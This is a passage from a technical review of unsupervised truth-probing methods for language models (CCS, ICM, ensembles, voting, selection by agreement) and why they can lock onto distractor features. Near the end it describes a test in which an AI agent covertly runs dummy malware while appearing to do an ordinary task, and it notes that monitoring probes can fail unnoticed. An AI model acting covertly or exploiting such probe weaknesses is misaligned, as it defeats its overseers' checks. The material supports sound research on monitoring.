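The balance of labels can also drift. Once most examples in the prompt are labelled "True", the model becomes more likely to answer "True", which makes the next prompt more one-sided. Bootstrapping prevents this by filling its prompts with equal numbers of each label. This suits balanced data, but if 99% of the examples are true, most of the "False" labels in a balanced prompt must be wrong. ICM relies on its consistency rule to limit drift instead of balancing its prompts. Nobody has tested whether drift towards one label caused the collapse on Alpaca in the replication, but it might explain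 why short prompts with random, balanced labels did well there.

Fine-tuning can strengthen the loop because the labels change the model. Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label 512 examples, fine-tuned it on them, and used the updated model to label the next 512. This worked well with training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, some methods stopped improving and others fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. When the model was trained on correct labels, accuracy was about 10 points higher with the larger set than with the smaller one.

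One pass through the data takes about four rounds of feedback with 2,000 examples and nearly 60 with 30,000. When Shrivastava and colleagues generated all the labels once and kept them fixed, the collapse disappeared, which supports the feedback explanation. However, the extra data still didn't improve results, and with small training sets, fixing the labels made one of the methods perform significantly worse. They did not test ICM on the larger sets.

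### When a search for coherence should find truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of these methods. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, computed one answer at a time:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

Coherence predicts each answer $a_n$ only from the earlier ones, whereas mutual predictability predicts each label from all the others. Sequential scoring reduces the advantage of a constant labelling but does not remove it. Suppose an ideal predictor gives a 1% prior probability to the rule "every label is True" and otherwise expects labels to match the facts 90% of the time. For 20 examples, half of them true, mutual predictability (in natural logarithms) is about 0 for the constant labelling and −2.1 for the correct one, so the constant one scores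 higher. Coherence is −4.6 for the constant labelling and −2.1 for the correct one, because it counts the rule's low prior probability once. With 60 examples, the constant labelling's coherence is still −4.6 but the correct one's falls to −6.3, so the constant labelling scores higher on both measures.

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one answer given the rest. They show that under mild conditions the long-run distribution of answers does not depend on the starting point. In that distribution, the probability of each set of answers is proportional to its joint probability raised to a power $\beta$, so a high $\beta$ concentrates the search on the most coherent sets. This result holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps. A high $\beta$ can leave the search stuck in one region for a long time, during which the answers still depend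 on the starting point.

In ICM, the ratio $\alpha/T$ plays roughly the role of $\beta$. With $\alpha = 50$, the ratio starts at 5 and reaches about 39 after 1,000 steps. Qiu and colleagues recommend a moderate $\beta$ to avoid settling on labels too early, so ICM's settings may make its results more dependent on the seed. This is only an analogy, because ICM picks the most likely label instead of drawing one at random.

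The researchers' own experiment used the most seeds of any in this family of methods. They ran Gibbs sampling for 40 rounds on 100 GSM8K problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 seeds and drawing a new set of problems for each. In early trials, some runs collapsed and results varied a lot between seeds, so the researchers drew half of the answers using the original prompt context instead of the current one. With the best setting, average accuracy then rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Peak accuracy averaged 45.9% across runs, but finding each run's peak requires the answer key.

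The reported standard errors imply that the standard deviation across seeds grew from 4.8 to 8.0 points. The random choice of problems would account for about 4.3 points at the start and 4.8 at the end, so most of the growth came from the search. Runs peaked at round 19.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 16 rounds. Peaks spread evenly over the run would have had a standard deviation of about 12, so many runs must have peaked near the beginning or the end. Stopping every run at round 20 would have missed those peaks.

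Even a search that reliably finds the most coherent answers will find the truth only if the true answers are the most coherent. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes this likely, because a model trained on a large body of text gives low probability to answers that conflict with well-established facts. For learning from a mix of labelled and unlabelled data, they prove that a particular lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is closest to the process that generates correct answers. They acknowledge that this worst-case result does not show that the method beats others in typical cases. For searches without an explicit term for labelled examples, they offer a conjecture and a heuristic argument, which suggest that too many unlabelled examples can overwhelm what the model learned from its training data.

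Shrivastava and colleagues leave open whether the pretrained model contains enough information to single out the right set of answers. They expect problems where a prominent and consistent human belief is wrong, since the model may have learned that belief as well as the truth. If the false belief is more coherent than the truth, a better search will make runs with different seeds converge on the false belief more often.

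## Choosing or combining runs without labels

When runs disagree, a researcher can keep one or combine several. Keeping the right one without labels requires a score, computed only from the runs and the unlabelled data, that is higher for runs that found truth than for the others.

Suppose that 40% of runs find truth, the rest find a distractor, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring of ten independent runs. If truth always scores higher, this succeeds when at least one run finds truth, which has probability $1 - 0.6^{10} = 0.994$. If the score is unrelated to truth, the probability of success is 0.4, the same as for a single run. If the distractor always scores higher, this succeeds only when all ten runs find truth, which has probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001.

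Most scores would fall between these cases. The table adds two more cases, in which the scores of both kinds of run follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Scores of runs that found truth | Chance that the best of ten found truth |
|---|---|
| Always higher | 99.4% |
| Higher by one standard deviation on average | 75% |
| No different | 40% |
| Lower by one standard deviation on average | 11% |
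| Always lower | 0.01% |

Extra runs improve the odds in the first two rows and worsen them in the last two. A researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which row applies. They could find out on a labelled dataset, but a different row may apply to the unlabelled questions.

### The lowest loss

Burns and colleagues fit CCS ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. This should remove runs in which the optimiser got stuck or reached a degenerate solution, because their loss is higher. Selecting by loss is less promising for telling truth from a distractor, since the loss can be equally low for any yes-or-no feature.

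The two losses will usually differ a little in practice. The confidence loss is lower along high-variance directions, so choosing the run with the lowest loss tends to favour the more prominent feature. In the earlier toy model with two features, 70% of runs found truth when truth was twice as strong as the distractor, and 30% did when it was half as strong. If the stronger feature always has the lower loss, the best of ten runs finds truth almost every time when truth is stronger and almost never when the distractor is. Selecting by loss therefore gives a much less variable result than a single run, but one that is no more likely to be right when the distractor is stronger.

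In Levinstein and Herrmann's results, the loss ranked the three layers correctly by accuracy, but none was worth choosing because even the best scored only 57%.

The loss also depends on properties of the probe that have no effect on its answers. The averaged answer is "Yes" exactly when $p(x_i^+) > p(x_i^-)$. Since the function $\sigma$ always increases, this is the same as

$$\theta^\top\left[\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)\right] > 0$$

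The constant $b$ has cancelled out, and doubling $\theta$ would not change the sign. But changing $b$ or doubling $\theta$ can alter the loss considerably, so two runs with the same direction can give identical answers and have different losses.

This helps explain a result in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger found that the CCS loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything, although accuracy was still high. Burns and colleagues had published a histogram of a probe's answers for copa with UnifiedQA, which turned out to show the training data. When Roger plotted the test data as well, many answers were close to 0.5, often because the probe had confidently judged both "Yes" and "No" to be true, or both to be false. The probe had overfitted the training data but still usually leaned towards the right answer.

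Suppose "Yes" is correct and the probe gives 0.10 to the "Yes" text and 0.01 to the "No" text. The averaged answer is 0.545, which is correct, but the loss is $(0.11 - 1)^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.79$. If a quarter of the test pairs look like this and the rest have a loss of 0.01, the average loss is 0.21, so the probe could answer every question correctly and still have a higher loss than a constant guess.

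A researcher who rejected every probe with a test loss above 0.2 would therefore lose some accurate ones. Test loss might still be useful for ranking runs, because Roger compared it with a fixed threshold and not with the accuracy of each seed. In one of Roger's comparisons, removing the regularisation, which keeps the weights small, made the test loss much worse and reduced accuracy somewhat. Plotting test loss against accuracy for many seeds would show how consistently higher loss goes with lower accuracy. Test loss requires no labels, so it would be a practical score if it worked.

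Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss. Researchers who followed Burns's suggestion to train on the questions they care about would also have no test loss, only training loss, which overfitting can make low for any run.

### Eigenvalues, ICM's score and the choice of layer

In Schouten and Bloem's closed-form method, a small gap between the first eigenvalue and the rest can be a reason not to trust a run.

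The gap does not identify the right direction, however, since truth came second to sentiment on copa. The lack of a clear gap can also be a false warning, as on snli, where the eigenvalues decline gradually but the first eigenvector still scored 82% at the answer word. A large gap can mislead too, because when Farquhar and colleagues added Alice's stated opinion, the first eigenvalue would probably have stood out clearly but corresponded to the wrong feature.

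ICM scores each labelling with $U$, so a researcher could run several searches and keep the labels with the highest $U$. The searches would have to use the same $\alpha$ and label the same examples, because $U$ is a sum over examples. Even then, a constant labelling can score higher than the correct one. A constant labelling is easy to spot, but labels that follow a coherent set of false beliefs would look like an ordinary result.

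Researchers also have to decide when to stop a search, and Shrivastava and colleagues point out that they can't assume they will have a good enough validation set to guide that decision. In their failed replication, Shrivastava and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the labels but not ICM's score, so it is unclear whether the two peaked at the same time. If they did, a researcher could use the score to decide when to stop.

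Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the ICM work that people still have to provide something like a task description, because the algorithm gives them limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

Choosing the best layer by its accuracy also uses labels. Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose both the layer and the sign of their unsupervised probes, so their scores measure how well the methods work when labels are available for both choices.

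### A precedent for selection by agreement

Agreement between runs is an appealing score because it requires only the runs' outputs. Researchers have tested it on a similar problem, learning disentangled representations. A disentangled representation describes an image with a short list of numbers, each corresponding to one property, such as an object's colour, size or position. An entangled representation may contain the same information, but its individual numbers mix several properties.

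In a disentangled representation of an image, each number captures one property of the image. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unsupervised learning cannot find such representations without inductive biases in both the method and the data. This is partly because the models usually assume that the numbers follow a distribution that looks the same in every direction. Rotating the axes mixes the properties but leaves this distribution unchanged, so the mixed version can fit the images equally well.

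They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and how to select a model without labels remained an open question. Farquhar and colleagues describe their own results on truth probes as analogous.

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed an answer based on the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy one is unhappy in its own way. They assume that disentangled representations resemble one another, while entangled ones differ. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

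1. Train several models with different seeds for each combination of settings.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings.
3. Measure how closely the numbers in one model match those in the other, ignoring their order and signs.
4. Give each model the median of its similarity scores.

Across 5,400 models, UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four metrics that use labels, or 0.60 when the comparisons included models with other settings. The four metrics correlated only slightly better with one another, averaging 0.67. Even a few comparisons per model gave a useful ranking. In one test, the correlation with a metric that uses labels was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45.

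UDR also predicted how useful the models would be. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with fairness on a classification task, compared with 0.72 for the metrics that use labels.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) later applied the idea to language models, using a version of UDR to choose training settings. It notes that there seems to be no unsupervised way to tell good seeds from bad ones. The method compares all ten pairs of runs from five seeds and takes the median similarity. This picks settings that give reproducible results, but does not identify which of the five seeds to use.

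### When the wrong runs agree

Duan and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect good runs to agree. Earlier work had shown that the type of model they studied tends to separate properties by how much each one changes the image. For example, moving an object usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so different seeds should separate these properties in the same way. The evidence that bad runs differ from one another was mostly empirical.

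Agreement between runs is less well supported as a way to choose truth probes, because runs should give similar answers whether they all find truth or all find the same distractor.

Suppose that four of ten runs find truth and each run follows the feature it found on 95% of questions, with independent errors. Two runs that found truth then agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of questions. The next table gives a run's average agreement with the other nine, depending on what the six failed runs do. It assumes that the distractor is unrelated to truth.

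| The six failed runs | Average agreement of a truth run | Average agreement of a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Guess independently | 63.5% | 50% |
| Follow one distractor | 63.5% | 72.5% |

Choosing the run with the highest average agreement selects a truth run in the first case and a distractor run in the second. The truth runs have the same agreement in both cases, so no fixed threshold could separate the cases.

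The median does worse in the first case. A run that finds truth agrees closely with only three of the other nine, so its median agreement is about 50%, the same as for a run that guesses. At least six of the ten runs have to find truth before their median agreement is higher than that. Duan and colleagues describe a similar problem they call the herd effect, in which a single good model among many bad ones gets a low score because no other model matches it.

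If the failed runs all find the same distractor, selection by agreement picks whichever feature more runs found. If each of ten runs has a 40% chance of finding truth, this method picks truth only about 27% of the time, with ties broken at random. Picking a run at random would find truth 40% of the time.

Something like this second case happened when Farquhar and colleagues added random words to film reviews. The CCS seeds that followed the added word agreed perfectly with one another, so choosing runs by agreement would probably have selected them. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, high agreement among the seeds would have made a wrong result look reliable.

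Agreement is better evidence if the runs also differ in prompt, layer or method, because a distractor that depends on one wording should disappear when the wording changes. But a political leaning or a common misconception might remain through all of these changes. Different methods can also share weaknesses. For example, CCS and CRC-TPC agree more often than independent classifiers of the same accuracy would.

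### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have studied how to judge several predictors without knowing the right answers. *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression* (2017) traces the problem for classifiers to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979, and adapts their model to numerical predictions in order to identify the best and worst predictors.

A simple version for three classifiers shows what such methods can do. Suppose that half of the statements are true, and that each classifier is equally accurate on true and false statements. Let $b_i = 2a_i - 1$, where $a_i$ is the accuracy of classifier $i$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the share of statements on which classifiers $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, $c_{ij} = b_i b_j$, and therefore

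$$b_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of statements, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of $c$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $b_1^2 = 0.64$. The first classifier's accuracy is therefore 90%, or 10% if its sign is reversed. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

The calculation assumes that the classifiers have nothing in common except truth. If all three instead followed Alice's opinion with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the agreement rates and the estimates would be the same. The estimates measure how well each classifier tracks whatever feature the three share.

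*JuryProbe* (2026) tests directly for shared errors. It gives a panel of AI judges deliberately corrupted claims, then compares the rate at which all the judges accept the same false claim with the product of their individual error rates. If each of three judges accepts 20% of false claims, independent errors would produce a unanimous mistake on only 0.8% of them. A much higher rate means that unanimity is weak evidence. The same test would suit a set of truth probes, but it requires claims known to be false, and it might miss errors that the probes share on other kinds of claim.

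### Voting

A researcher can avoid choosing a run by taking a majority vote. Suppose that each run follows truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise follows one distractor that all the failed runs share. A vote of 11 runs follows truth if at least six of them do:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75$$

With 101 runs, the probability rises to about 98%. But if each run has only a 40% chance of finding truth, the majority vote is right 25% of the time with 11 runs and about 2% of the time with 101. Whenever that chance is below 50%, voting does worse than a single run, and adding runs makes it worse.

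The 75% figure is the share of ensembles that would be right, not the share of questions each would answer correctly. The same runs form the majority on every question where truth and the distractor give different answers, so about three in four ensembles would get all of those questions right and the rest would get all of them wrong.

Failed runs do much less damage to a majority vote if their errors are independent. With four perfect runs and seven that guess independently, the majority is right whenever at least two of the seven guesses are right. This happens 94% of the time, even though most of the runs failed.

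A vote also requires the runs to have matching signs, because two truth probes with opposite signs cancel out. A researcher can reverse any run that disagrees with the others on most questions. This works for runs that share a feature, but runs that follow unrelated features agree on about half of the questions, so chance largely determines their relative sign.

In the comments on Roger's post, one reader asked whether combining the 20 orthogonal probes would beat the best single one, and expected that it would, reasoning that orthogonal probes use roughly uncorrelated information. Roger doubted it would help much, since a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, and supervised training would already have found the combination if it were better. A commenter answered that averaging can still improve results on test data by cancelling uncorrelated errors, but neither side ran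 the experiment. Orthogonal probes may make correlated errors, however, because activations are correlated across directions.

### Ensembles and combined methods in practice

Canavan and colleagues tested ensembles, reasoning that one of several unsupervised predictors might find truth even if it is not the most prominent feature. Each ensemble contained 128 or 256 predictors, which were either random probes or the top principal components of the contrast-pair differences. They combined the predictors' scores in two ways.

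Consensus weighting adds probes to an ensemble one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This aligns the probes' signs but keeps every probe, so the method cannot favor probes that track truth over probes that track other features.

The other scheme uses labels from an easy task, statements about which of two numbers is larger. Each probe's weight depends on its AUROC on that task:

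$$w_i = \frac{e^{(\text{AUROC}_i - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(\text{AUROC}_j - 0.5)/0.1}}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. Even so, if one of 128 probes had an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest were at 0.5, that probe would receive only 30% of the total weight. A probe whose scores vary widely also has more influence on the sum. Canavan and colleagues tried scaling every probe's scores to the same variance, but this lowered performance on the mathematics problems with a professor's answer.

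They also trained a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped the hard questions would reveal the available features and the labels on the easy questions would rule out the wrong ones.

| Test | Result for ensembles and the combined loss |
|---|---|
| Political statements, where political leaning is the distractor | Only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more than political leaning |
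| Reader comments, where toxicity is the distractor | Every method followed toxicity about as much as sexual explicitness, or more |
| Malicious computer commands, with 99% or 100% safe training examples | AUROC of 0.75 at most |
| Mathematics mixed with political opinions | Relative confidence below 60% |

The computer-command test used sequences of ten commands. In the malicious ones, an AI agent downloaded and ran a dummy malware file while appearing to work on an ordinary task. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained only on the easy number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87. Adding the unsupervised loss to training on the same easy labels lowered this by at least 0.12, to no more than 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the easy-task probe scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

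The last row measures whether a method is more confident about mathematics than about political opinions that have no correct answer. If $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics, $P$ for those on political opinions, and $X$ for an equal mixture of the two, relative confidence is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

Relative confidence is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if the scores on political opinions hardly vary and lie near the average for mathematics. If the averages are equal, a value of 60% means that the variance for mathematics is only 1.5 times the variance for politics. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60% relative confidence. This is a reason not to use confidence to choose between runs, since a probe's confidence can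 be about as high on political opinions, where there is no truth to find.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that the new methods help with some distractors but do not solve the problem. They also warn about uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. In such uses, nobody would have labels from the real task, so a method could fail for a long time before anyone found out.

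### How many truth-like features there are

Choosing a run would be easier if Burns is right that a model has only a few truth-like features. An unsupervised method could then find the candidates, and a little extra information would identify the right one.

Choosing one of $k$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 k$ bits, and a perfectly informative yes-or-no answer supplies one bit, so three such answers would be enough for eight candidates. Roger estimated that 20 bits or more are needed, but that estimate counts probes that may all give nearly the same answers, in which case the choice among them hardly matters.

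The rival candidates that Farquhar and colleagues describe are the beliefs of different groups and individuals. These are a more serious problem because they would give different answers.

A large number of candidates would not by itself make the choice impossible, because identifying one takes only about 10 bits among a thousand candidates and about 20 among a million. A few trusted labels can therefore be enough. If 19 rivals each match the truth on a random half of the questions, 11 labelled questions will rule out all of them with 99% probability.

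Some rival features match truth far more often than that. A feature that represents what well-informed people believe would give the right answer to nearly every question that people can label reliably, and might differ from truth only on those they cannot. More labels of the same kind would do little to distinguish the two. The number of truth-like features in a model therefore matters less than whether researchers have any reliable information about the questions on which the closest candidates disagree.
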